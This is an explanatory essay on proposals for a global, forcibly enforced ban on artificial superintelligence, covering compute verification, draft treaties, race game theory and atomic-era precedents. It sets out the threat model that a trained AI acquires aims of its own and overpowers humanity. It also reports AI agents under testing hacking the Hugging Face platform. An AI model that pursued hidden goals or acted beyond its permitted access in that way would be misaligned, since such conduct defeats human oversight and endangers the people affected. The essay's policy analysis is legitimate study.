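# Enforcing a global ban on superintelligence: surveillance, force and the choice of enforcer

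## What an enforced halt is and how the proposals developed

An enforced halt is a worldwide ban on developing artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, that states would enforce through inspections, sanctions and, as a last resort, military force. Most of its supporters believe that a superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone on Earth. The best known, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. He presented the idea to a general audience in *TIME* magazine in March 2023, and since then he and others who share his fears have drafted three treaties. The latest, which MIRI published in November 2025, has fifteen articles and is more than fifty pages long with its appendices. No government has adopted any of them.

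### Superintelligence and the hardware behind it

The definition above compares a machine with people. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the model treaty that accompanied Yudkowsky's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It*, instead counts an AI as ASI if its abilities are so far beyond ours that "it could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity." This ties the ban to the harm it is meant to prevent, but inspectors cannot use the definition because nobody can safely test for that ability. The drafts therefore regulate things that inspectors can count, mainly computing power, and the book's treaty presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build ASI.

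The term "superintelligence" has since become ambiguous. In September 2026 the White House announced that the United States and China would refer to AI in general as "super intelligence", or SI, President Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). When American officials speak of an agreement on SI, they usually mean ordinary AI.

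The proposals focus on computing power because building a modern AI system takes so much of it. Engineers start with a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and run a program that changes those numbers slightly, over and over, until the network performs well on an enormous body of data. This process is called training, and each adjustment requires arithmetic. Researchers measure the total, the training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps such as one multiplication or addition. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. By 2025 about thirty models had passed that mark, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its November report.

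Developers do this much arithmetic on AI chips, which are processors designed to carry out huge numbers of multiplications at the same time. The drafts use one of these chips, Nvidia's H100, as their unit of measurement. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Even so, a single H100 running continuously would take about 320 years to perform 10^25 operations. Ten thousand of them, wired together, would take about twelve days at full speed, and somewhat longer in practice because chips are idle part of the time while they wait for data. So developers of the most capable models, called "frontier" models, have trained them on large clusters of chips with fast connections.

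Clusters of that size give states something to look for, which software by itself does not. Andrea Miotti (2026), founder of the campaign group ControlAI, makes this argument most plainly in the essay *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. The American firm Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures almost all of them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. The finished data centres draw as much power as small cities and are visible from space. The Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates using freely available satellite pictures. Miotti compares this to the industrial effort behind a nuclear weapon, which is also large and mostly traceable.

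The comparison holds only as long as dangerous AI needs a lot of hardware, which may not be true of future methods. Miotti expects better algorithms and more efficient chips to reduce the amount needed, possibly within a few years, until monitoring no longer works. He gives this as a reason to hurry, but it is equally a reason to doubt that a ban enforced through chips could last for decades. The treaty proposal on If Anyone Builds It similarly concedes that enforcement "might become substantially more difficult" if researchers found a way to build advanced AI with few specialised chips.

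The bottleneck also constrains some countries more than others. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), said that China has been ordering few of the Nvidia chips it is still allowed to buy and is developing its own. He thinks the Chinese are "probably many years behind". If he is right, Western control of the supply chain will matter a good deal for some time, but its value will decline, and a ban meant to outlast it needs China's consent.

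### The TIME article of March 2023

Yudkowsky's article appeared on 29 March 2023, a week after an open letter had asked AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. He thought the letter asked for far too little. The field had taken more than sixty years to reach its current abilities, he wrote, and making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long. He also thought researchers could not learn from a failed first attempt, because it would kill everyone.

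Yudkowsky asked for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs. Governments would shut down all large clusters and set a ceiling on the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, then lower it as algorithms improved. They would track every chip sold and immediately sign agreements to stop forbidden work from moving abroad. No government or military would be exempt. He considered one exception, for systems trained only on problems in biology, but said he would drop it if it complicated matters.

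The piece discussed enforcement in only a few sentences, which became its most famous. It argued that if intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, other countries should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should be willing "to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". It also argued that diplomats should make explicit that preventing extinction by AI took priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies would accept some risk of such an exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs.

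Within days a reporter had raised the article at a White House press briefing, and some readers had concluded that Yudkowsky wanted nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. He replied on Twitter that he had proposed conventional strikes, not nuclear ones. The nuclear risk he meant was possible retaliation by the country under attack, and he thought the taboo against using nuclear weapons first still made sense. He wanted the threat spelled out in advance so that no government would misjudge it, and he blamed vagueness on such matters for the start of both world wars.

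The correction is consistent with the article, which mentions running a risk of nuclear exchange but never starting one. Readers who took the ranking of extinction above nuclear war as permission to start one had misread it, though the sentence is so stark that their mistake is understandable. Yudkowsky still confirmed that the coalition should bomb the data centre even if its owner had never signed anything, possessed nuclear weapons and threatened to use them in reply.

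He granted that this was unusual, since arms treaties normally bind only the states that join them. The nearest precedent he could offer was Israel's bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981. He argued that a plan that needed every country to volunteer could not work, but a coalition prepared to act against outsiders might succeed even if, say, Russia stayed out. When critics accused him of calling for violence, he answered that all law ultimately rests on force, and that lawful force under a treaty differs from private violence. He added that he did not expect any of this to happen and instead expected everyone to die.

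### Three draft treaties

The article had large gaps as a policy. Yudkowsky gave no figure for the ceiling, proposed no inspectors and did not say who would decide whether a suspected data centre was in breach. People who agreed with him about the danger have been trying to fill these gaps since.

Miotti and the policy researcher Akash Wasil made the first attempt later in 2023, with a draft "Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence". Its central measure was a global ban on training any AI with more than 10^24 FLOP, a cap that a yearly conference in Geneva would review. The treaty prohibited human-level AI as well as superintelligence. States would declare their large concentrations of advanced chips, rehearse stopping a training run in an emergency, and later negotiate over an international enforcement agency. That agency could lift the moratorium if it found compelling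 evidence that it could build such systems safely. The treaty would have needed only two ratifications to enter into force.

The treaty does not include airstrikes. States would report suspected violations to the United Nations Security Council and settle disputes over the treaty peacefully, so any use of force would be up to the Council, where each of five powers holds a veto. Anyone who agreed with Yudkowsky that a single breach could end humanity would find this enforcement weak.

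In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and put an annotated model treaty online with it. In the annotations, the drafters admit to knowing little international law, call their numbers best guesses and expect real negotiators to spread the contents over several treaties. The obligations are nonetheless far-reaching. The drafters borrow much from the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states with nuclear weapons promise not to help others get them, but they consider that promise too weak. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired the bomb despite the NPT. The world has lived with that, but the drafters do not believe it could live with even one superintelligence. Their treaty therefore requires Parties, the states that join, to "assist, or not impede" reasonable efforts to prevent development in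 non-Party states as well. It also bars non-Parties from owning AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. The treaty text also provides for the use of force, under the name "Protective Actions".

MIRI's Technical Governance Team followed in November with "An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence", by Aaron Scher and colleagues. Its articles limit the size of training runs and restrict research that could make small runs dangerous. They also require AI chips to be moved into monitored facilities and new chips to be tracked from the factory, and they allow short-notice inspections when one state suspects another. A state that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice, during which the other states may ensure that it does not keep the means to build ASI.

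MIRI explains in its summary why the team's proposal includes military action. Governments that came to believe in the danger might attack a foreign AI project whether or not a treaty allowed it. MIRI argues that a treaty can at least give them something to try first, such as verification between states that distrust each other and a procedure for disputes, and can confine any attack to narrow targets. Critics can reply that writing the option down makes it easier to use.

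The two MIRI texts are very similar in their technical parts, including the numbering of most articles and the size of cluster that must be monitored. They differ over who governs. The September treaty is open to all countries from the start and creates an International Superintelligence Agency with a council of fifteen, made up of the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten states elected by region. Most decisions, including approval of a surprise inspection, need only a majority, so either the United States or China could lose a vote about its own laboratories. The November agreement starts with only the United States and China, which form the whole Executive Council and act only by consensus. Other states may join the agreement, but the council might never grow beyond those two. A smaller agency, the Coalition Technical Body, keeps the registers and coordinates inspections.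 From here on, "the MIRI draft" means only the November text, which is the later and fuller of the two.

MIRI outlines a gradual path to the agreement, since it does not expect the two powers to sign right away. They would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking their own chips. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and warn each other of major training runs. They would negotiate limits that each can verify, and try to persuade the holdouts, only after these steps.

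### Who wanted a ban in 2026

By 2026 the call for a ban had spread well beyond MIRI, though most of the newer supporters did not propose using force. In the autumn of 2025, leading AI scientists called for a prohibition on superintelligence, together with political opponents such as Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to Barack Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. Admiral Mike Mullen, once the most senior officer in the American armed forces, joined them. Miotti also counts more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada who warn of extinction and want binding limits, up to and including a ban.

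Miotti's own essay came out in the online magazine *Persuasion* in June 2026. He wants the United States to outlaw superintelligence at home and then build a coalition that does the same and checks on its members. He lists export controls, sanctions and cooperation between intelligence services as measures against outsiders. He does not list bombing, although he remarks that the size of data centres makes "potential intervention" possible. It is unclear whether he rejects military force or merely thinks it unwise to mention.

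The campaign grew louder in September, after a summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Miotti (2026) wrote in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should not wait for another such warning. National legislators had also taken up the cause. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in the United States and Britain, and *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported on one that would make an American ban permanent. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked every country for something narrower. His *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) called for licences, legal liability and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive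 self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He would bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from the market.

No treaty banning superintelligence exists, and as of early December 2026 no governments are known to be negotiating one. They have been discussing supervision instead. On 21 September Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), in which the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing and perhaps an international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. In November the French presidency released the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), whose supporters committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They also want advanced AI to be "widely available to all", nearly the opposite of what MIRI wants. Trump told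 the United Nations in September that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

At a summit in Washington that month, the United States and China, the two countries on which the MIRI draft depends, agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI and set up a channel for handling incidents. CBS News judged in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* that the meeting "produced no major breakthroughs". Neither government has presented the channel as a step towards limits on training, though on paper it looks like an early step on MIRI's path. Berkowitz noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using it. In November Trump and Xi agreed that a human should be involved in any major military action that uses AI. Bessent, who announced this, said in the same interview that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. The two presidents are due to meet again in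 mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and AsiaOne listed tariffs as the business left over for them.

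## Why supporters say the ban must be backed by force

Yudkowsky and MIRI argue that a ban on ASI needs military force behind it. In their view, ASI built by anyone endangers everyone, so a single violation is enough to cause a catastrophe, and stopping only some developers just delays it. They conclude that the ban has to bind every country and that someone has to enforce it.

### From a shared danger to a universal rule

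Supporters trace the danger to the way engineers make AI. Kraus (2025) sets out their reasoning in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Training produces billions of numbers that nobody can read as a programmer reads code. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a system trained to succeed at difficult tasks to acquire aims of its own, which would probably differ from the ones its makers intended. A superintelligence with such aims would have little reason to keep people alive and could easily defeat them. This would be true whoever built it, so the builders would die with everyone else.

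In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay of April 2026, Yudkowsky argues that distance offers no protection from ASI. Even if data centres were legal only in Iceland, he says, they could still produce the ASI that kills people everywhere else. He would let companies and willing customers decide about products that endanger only those customers, and let cities or countries set their own rules for things that harm bystanders, such as cigarette smoke. But he argues that a product that kills people on the other side of the planet needs a treaty.

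Yudkowsky thinks that nobody in the industry is indispensable. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, Google would replace him. If Google itself gave up, its researchers would move to other companies and Nvidia would sell its chips to someone else. Yudkowsky contrasts this with campaigns against coal, where closing one power station leaves the world slightly cooler. He thinks closing 5% of AI research would save nobody, because everyone would still die, only a little later.

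A calculation with invented numbers shows why supporters insist on covering everyone. Suppose twenty actors could build ASI and each independently has a 2% chance of trying in any year. The chance that none of them tries is 0.98 multiplied by itself twenty times, or about 67%, so the chance of at least one attempt is about 33% a year and 98% over ten years. Removing half the actors lowers the yearly figure to 18%, but the ten-year figure only to 87%. If all twenty remain but inspectors and soldiers stop 95 of every 100 attempts, the chance that at least one gets through drops to about 2% a year and 18% over ten years.

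Real actors are not independent, because one country's attempt would tempt others and a shared fear would hold them all back. An attempt may also fail without any enforcement. But the example shows how effective enforcement would have to be, since even a system that catches nearly everyone would mostly just delay superintelligence.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) identifies a gap in the case Yudkowsky and Soares make in their book. Even if building ASI causes catastrophe, it does not follow that a treaty is the best way to prevent it, or that governments must enact one now, and they argue for those two claims far less fully. Supporters of force must also explain why promises would not be enough, since a rule can apply to every country without anyone threatening to bomb those who break it.

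### Hobbes on promises without a sword

The classic explanation comes from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. In *Leviathan* (1651), he imagined two people living without any government who agree that each will do something for the other later. He argued that whoever goes first "has no assurance the other will perform after", because words alone are too weak to restrain ambition and greed. The one who goes first therefore puts himself at an enemy's mercy, and any reasonable suspicion that the other won't perform makes the agreement void.

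This can happen even when both sides are honest, as long as each fears that the other might not be. A power strong enough to compel them both removes that fear and makes it safe to comply first. This is why Hobbes wrote that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". An American president who closed the country's largest computing clusters without knowing what China was doing would be taking the risk of complying first.

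Hobbes also answered a "fool" who asks why he should keep an agreement when he would gain by breaking it, especially if the gain put him beyond other people's power. Hobbes replied that nobody can survive without allies, and that a known cheat can keep his allies only through their mistakes. This reply is less convincing for ASI, since a state that controlled an ASI might not need allies. But Hobbes added that an act likely to destroy the person who does it is unreasonable even if he happens to benefit from it, and Yudkowsky and Soares would say the same of building ASI.

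Hobbes thought that states suffer less than individuals do from having no ruler above them. In chapter 13 he describes kings facing one another in the "posture of gladiators", with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. Their subjects can still work behind these defences, so they are spared the misery of people without a government. An opponent of an enforced halt can fairly quote this passage, since it suggests that rival states can live with mutual fear.

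Supporters can answer that the passage assumes defences that work, and that no fort would protect a state from someone else's superintelligence. Hobbes began his argument about individuals by observing that the weakest can kill the strongest. If a middling state could kill everyone by building ASI, states would be in much the same position. However, this answer depends on the belief that ASI would be lethal, and the MIRI draft only partly supplies Hobbes's remedy, because it puts no power above the United States and China, each of which can block the Executive Council.

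### What leaders believe about the race

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay by a philosophy teacher, uses a simple game-theory model to work out what two states can expect when each can build ASI or hold off. If neither builds, nothing changes. If one builds, it either dominates the other or loses control of the ASI, which destroys both. If both build, each has an equal chance of getting there first, with the same risk of catastrophe.

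In this invented example, winning is worth 20 points, losing −20 and catastrophe −180. If leaders believe the chance of catastrophe is 5%, a state that builds alone can expect 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 180 = 10 points. The other payoffs are calculated the same way, and together they produce a prisoner's dilemma. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| 5% chance of catastrophe | B holds off | B builds |
|---|---|---|
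| **A holds off** | 0, 0 | −28, 10 |
| **A builds** | 10, −28 | −9, −9 |

A does better by building whether or not B does. If B doesn't build, A gets 10 by building instead of 0, and if B does, A gets −9 instead of −28. The same is true of B, so both build and end up with −9, though both would have preferred the 0 they would get if neither built.

If leaders instead put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, the same calculation gives an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma.

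| 20% chance of catastrophe | B holds off | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds off** | 0, 0 | −52, −20 |
| **A builds** | −20, −52 | −36, −36 |

Here A wants to hold off if B does, and to build only if B builds. Mutual restraint is stable as long as each side is sure the other will hold off. The incentives change between the two tables when the chance of catastrophe equals W / (W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the catastrophe. With these numbers that is 20 / 200, or 10%. The tables differ only in the leaders' estimate of the danger, since the two states have the same weapons and the same rivalry in both.

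The role of force also differs between the two tables. In the prisoner's dilemma, a penalty of more than 10 points for building would make restraint the better choice if the other side also held off, and a penalty of more than 19 would make it the better choice whatever the other side did. In the assurance game, the two states mainly need to be able to check on each other. Yudkowsky's ban therefore requires less force if more leaders share his fears.

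In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a government that understood the threat would have no incentive to rush ahead. Their concern is that a leader who saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone might defect. They want monitoring and military force so that a coalition of powers that fear superintelligence can deter such a leader.

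Shared fear may not be enough to stop states from building superintelligence. In an example from *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman describe American leaders who believe there is a 10% chance that they would lose control of their own ASI, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they do not. If these leaders think Chinese dominance would be as bad as extinction, they will build. They would hold off if they thought the chance of a Chinese ASI was below 10%, and an enforced ban is meant to lower that estimate. Katzke and Futerman themselves conclude that the dangers of a race make it a trust dilemma, which states can escape if each becomes confident that the other will hold back.

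Inequality between states makes this harder. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and ask how bad the catastrophe must be before a state prefers to pause. By their formulas, two equal states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty will race if catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, each would pause only if it trusted the other to pause too, and above that each would pause even if the other raced. When one state is far ahead, it may be happy to pause while the weaker state races to overtake it. The weaker state would keep racing against a paused leader until catastrophe was about 4.2 times as bad as winning is good, compared with 1.6 for equal states. Enforcement would then have to work on a country with less to lose,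 even if it shared the general alarm.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, also find that cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived downsides outweigh the advantage of being first. They assume that one country will certainly build the technology, so their model fits a slower race better than a ban.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches the bleakest result. It models two players who are already racing, and each compares deploying first with letting the other deploy first. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same either way, so making the catastrophe larger does not slow either player. The right-hand columns above show the same effect. Once B builds, A loses 9 points to the risk of catastrophe in the first table and 36 in the second, whether or not A builds too, so only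 the fear of losing the race guides A's choice. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a side that holds its fire can expect to survive.

Tan's result is a strong objection to relying on fear alone, but it assumes that the rival will go ahead anyway. Supporters want inspections and force in order to change that expectation.

### Predictable force and private violence

Yudkowsky wrote *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Opponents of AI regulation were arguing that the belief that AI threatens human extinction leads to such attacks. Yudkowsky replied by developing the distinction he had drawn after the *TIME* article between lawful force and private violence.

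Yudkowsky agrees with the humorist P. J. O'Rourke that all taxation ultimately depends on a gun, but he thinks most people rightly see a difference between a tax collector and a bandit. In a well-run state, violence comes from a short list of known sources whose rules people can learn, and anyone who pays their taxes can expect not to be shot. He concedes that a law enforced this predictably can still be unjust. In his ideal case, nobody would ever use the force behind an ASI ban, because everyone would see it coming and comply.

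Yudkowsky still wants the threat spelled out in advance, and now gives North Korea as his example. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he says, diplomats should explain that the United States and China are terrified and will destroy the building unless North Korea shuts it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with any of its fifty or so nuclear bombs, since its leaders probably know how badly that would end for them.

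Private violence fails his test because nobody can predict or avoid it. He also considers it useless, since other people would carry on the victim's work. He compares it to killing puppies to cure a child's terminal cancer, which would not work however certain the parent is of the diagnosis. Attacks also reduce public sympathy for a movement.

One could object that an airstrike on one data centre among hundreds would achieve as little as an attack on one executive, because others would take its place. Yudkowsky answers that the strike would protect a ban that already held everywhere else. That seems right, but it means his argument does not support bombing data centres before such a ban exists.

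A reader objected in the comments that lawful and predictable force need not come from states. Governments often act capriciously, and Parliament fought Charles I in the name of rules he was breaking. The objection applies to the ban because governments would enforce it. Even if enforcement were predictable, a country that never signed could avoid attack only by obeying a rule it had rejected. Yudkowsky accepts this, but argues that a ban would not need a worldwide tyranny, because governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without one.

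### Whether a treaty can hold the powerful

One critic agreed with Yudkowsky about private violence but did not believe that international law could prevent extinction, because powerful states ignore it when it suits them. Ukraine gave up its nuclear warheads in 1994 in exchange for written assurances of its sovereignty from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia annexed part of Ukraine in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and still built nuclear weapons. The critic added that governments that might enforce an AI treaty often make grand commitments and then retreat from them.

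One critic argued that the United States and the Soviet Union avoided nuclear war because both expected to lose it, but a race to superintelligence looks winnable to leaders, and the winner might be able to prevent any retaliation. The critic thought this impression was probably wrong, but leaders act on the payoffs they perceive. Scientists disagree about the danger, and proof might arrive too late. A flawed treaty would also restrain the most careful laboratories but not those that cheat. The Soviet Union, for example, ran a huge secret bioweapons programme for years after it had promised not to.

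Readers who replied did not dispute most of the history. One pointed out that 21 years passed between North Korea signing the treaty and its first nuclear test, which suggests that the treaty had some effect. Ukraine's allies had sent a great deal of military aid even though nobody regarded that war as a threat to the whole species. Another reader observed that countries enforce many domestic laws unevenly, but these are still real laws. A third thought foreign cheats were a secondary problem because the American companies and officials in the lead did not intend to stop.

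The reply about North Korea is a good defence of treaties in general, but a weaker defence of this one. A delay of twenty-one years would help only if researchers used it to learn how to make ASI safe, because supporters believe the world could not recover from even one successful violation. The two sides disagree less about perceptions than they seem to. The critic expects leaders to keep seeing ASI as a prize, and Yudkowsky's plan depends on them seeing it as a danger to their own lives.

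### From near certainty to negligible risk

The case for force depends heavily on how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone, and people who have thought hard about this disagree enormously. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that AI had a 99.5% chance of killing him. If the risk is that high, there is nothing to gain by racing to build it. Even a strike that risks nuclear war can look safer than letting development continue, since a war would probably leave survivors.

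Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, who both run companies that build frontier AI, have put the risk at 10% or more, according to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. By the formula above, mutual restraint is the better choice at a 10% risk if catastrophe is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. Most people would say extinction is easily that bad. But a commenter noted that a leader who hoped ASI would cure ageing might value winning very highly.

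A moderate estimate of the danger from ASI also supports a halt more readily than it supports an attack. Suppose a suspect data centre has a one in ten chance of producing ASI. If ASI is almost sure to kill everyone, bombing the data centre removes a nearly 10% risk of extinction. If ASI has only a 10% chance of causing catastrophe, bombing removes a 1% risk, which the attackers must weigh against the risk of war.

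Hunter Ash, quoted in the same essay, gives no figure but claims to be about as far from the AI safety camp as possible. Ash grants the danger only for the sake of argument, and even then thinks deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom were well above 50%, because a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building ASI and using it are the same act. The formula supports a threshold that high only if the gain from winning is greater than the loss from catastrophe. But someone who thinks the risk is negligible has no reason to accept a ban at all, let alone a war to preserve it.

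Kraus holds a position between these. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled how hard it is to give an AI the right aims, whether an AI with the wrong ones would defeat humanity, or how society would change before superintelligence arrived. Less powerful systems might help researchers control stronger ones, for example. He still thinks even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. The Argument's reviewer, in *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, is similarly unsure, and suspects that companies will build systems that are superhuman in some respects but never reach general superintelligence. The reviewer still finds it outrageous that anyone is trying to reach it, but doubts that the world will give up the promised wealth without proof that superintelligence is possible, near and uncontrollable. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is too dangerous to wait for that proof.

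## Preventive war and world government in the first atomic decade

Between 1945 and about 1955, people who feared the atomic bomb faced many of the questions that an enforced ban on superintelligence raises now. They argued about whether inspection could work, whether a great power should be able to veto its own punishment, and whether the United States should threaten or attack the Soviet Union before the Soviets had a bomb. Such an attack would have been preventive (aimed at a danger that might arise later) rather than pre-emptive (aimed at an enemy whose attack the defender believes is imminent).

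### International ownership and certain punishment

In March 1946, five consultants gave the State Department the first detailed American plan for the international control of atomic energy. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the uranium and run the dangerous plants itself. Nations could do safer work, such as medical research, under licence. The report rejected the obvious alternative, in which nations would promise not to make bombs and inspectors would check that they complied. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for weapons, so inspectors would have to judge what its owners intended, and the owners could change their minds later. Historians usually call this the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after David Lilienthal, who chaired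 the consultants, and Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state who supervised them.

In June the financier Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented a revised version to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. In his speech, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces in full, he kept international ownership and explained how it would help inspectors. If only the Authority could lawfully run dangerous plants, any other plant discovered would be "an unambiguous danger signal". The MIRI draft requires states to move AI chips into monitored facilities for a similar reason. A large cluster anywhere else would then look suspicious, whatever its stated purpose.

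Baruch also wanted the Authority to have the sole right to research atomic explosives. He thought it could recognise cheating only if it knew more than the cheats. This part of the plan is hard to copy for AI, because an agency that led the world in superintelligence research would be doing what the ban forbids.

Baruch's main addition was penalties, as immediate and certain as possible, for possessing a bomb or the material for one, seizing the Authority's plants, obstructing its work, or running a dangerous project without a licence. Because the Soviet Union could have used its Security Council veto to block its own punishment, he proposed an exception to the veto for atomic energy: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

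His reason was what people now call breakout time. He estimated that a country starting from nothing would need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized an international plant might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret. He thought this left too little time for a long debate about how to respond.

### Why the negotiations failed

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded on 19 June by proposing a different treaty. States would first agree to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and, within three months, destroy all existing ones, which only the United States had at the time. Each country would then punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain.

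Baruch had offered the opposite order, in which the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control and punishment was working. Each government was asking the other to take the risk Hobbes described by complying first. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, neither side made any concessions in the six months after Baruch's speech.

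Moscow also objected to the proposed Authority, which would have decided by majority vote without answering to the Security Council. *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (Nuremberg Media, 2021), which is sympathetic to this objection, points out that the United States could count on a majority. Soviet leaders would have had to admit inspectors and accept punishment they could not veto, under a body that their main rival could expect to dominate.

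The commission approved the American plan on 31 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, and it had failed by early 1947.

A more generous offer might have failed too. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or even desirable. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in a 1946 paper, which the State Department later published, that they could see no realistic inspection system that would stop a country with an atomic industry from making bombs. They still wanted every effort made to find one, because they expected an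 arms race otherwise.

### World government by consent

Many of the scientists who had built the bomb thought a treaty on atomic energy would not be enough. In June 1945, a committee of them under the physicist James Franck had argued in the *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* that having more bombs than an enemy would not keep the United States safe from sudden attack, because an enemy afraid of being outgunned might be more tempted to strike first. After Hiroshima, Franck's colleagues campaigned for civilian and international control, and in 1946 Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein set up the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists.

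Einstein wanted a world government with enough power to guarantee every country's security. He proposed inviting the Soviet Union to join and, if it refused, starting without it but allowing it to join later. In late 1947 four leading Soviet scientists told him in an open letter that world government would serve as a cover for American domination. He replied that he saw no other way to remove the danger.

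The philosopher Bertrand Russell shared Einstein's goal but thought this plan avoided the main difficulty. A world government that left out the second strongest country would be hard to tell apart from an alliance against that country. Russell wanted an organisation limited to security, with the best weapons and the right to compel states that stayed out. In *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, Blitz finds some historical support for Russell's position, since states created both the League of Nations and the United Nations only after world wars had frightened them into giving up a little sovereignty.

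### Russell's ultimatum

Russell is the standard example of a humane thinker who recommended war because he feared the bomb, but Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, examined more than a dozen of his public statements from 1945 to 1948 and found his position less simple. In a private letter in September 1945, Russell wrote that only an American war on Russia within two years, followed by a world empire, could save the world, and that he "should not dream of advocating" it.

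Russell did advocate an ultimatum, from October 1945. The democracies would form a confederation and invite the Soviet Union to join. If it still refused after time for reflection, he thought they would be justified in going to war, and he remarked that a pretext "would not be difficult to find". He set four conditions for such a war: peaceful persuasion had failed, the war could be won without exhausting the victors, the world government would be democratic, and the aim was to make later wars less likely. In December 1947 he told an audience in London that he was inclined to think Russia would give way.

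Perkins calls this conditional preventive war and distinguishes it from a call to attack at once. He also thinks it matters morally whether the person making the threat expects it to succeed. Blitz would not call it advocacy of preventive war at all. He compares Russell to a police officer who threatens a suspect with the death penalty to get a confession, not an execution.

Another scholar, Douglas Lackey, thought the distinction almost disappeared in Russell's case, because the ultimatum demanded that the Soviet Union give up its sovereignty. Perkins replies that Russell wanted it to give up only the right to arm itself and make war, and would have let it remain socialist. Lackey still has a point, because the chance to avoid an attack by complying means little to a target that thinks complying would be nearly as bad. Stalin ran a police state that depended on secrecy, and he might well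 have thought that about admitting foreign inspectors. Yudkowsky's threat to the owner of an illegal data centre demands much less, although a government that expected ASI to decide its future might not think so.

In 1947 the American diplomat George Kennan pointed out another weakness of ultimatums. Blitz quotes his warning that tactless threats could make yielding too damaging for the Kremlin, even when it could see that yielding was sensible. Kennan wanted demands that the Kremlin could meet without losing much prestige. Yudkowsky, by contrast, prefers explicit threats. A government can try to do both by making the threat clearly in private, but a public treaty that names bombing as a penalty makes this harder.

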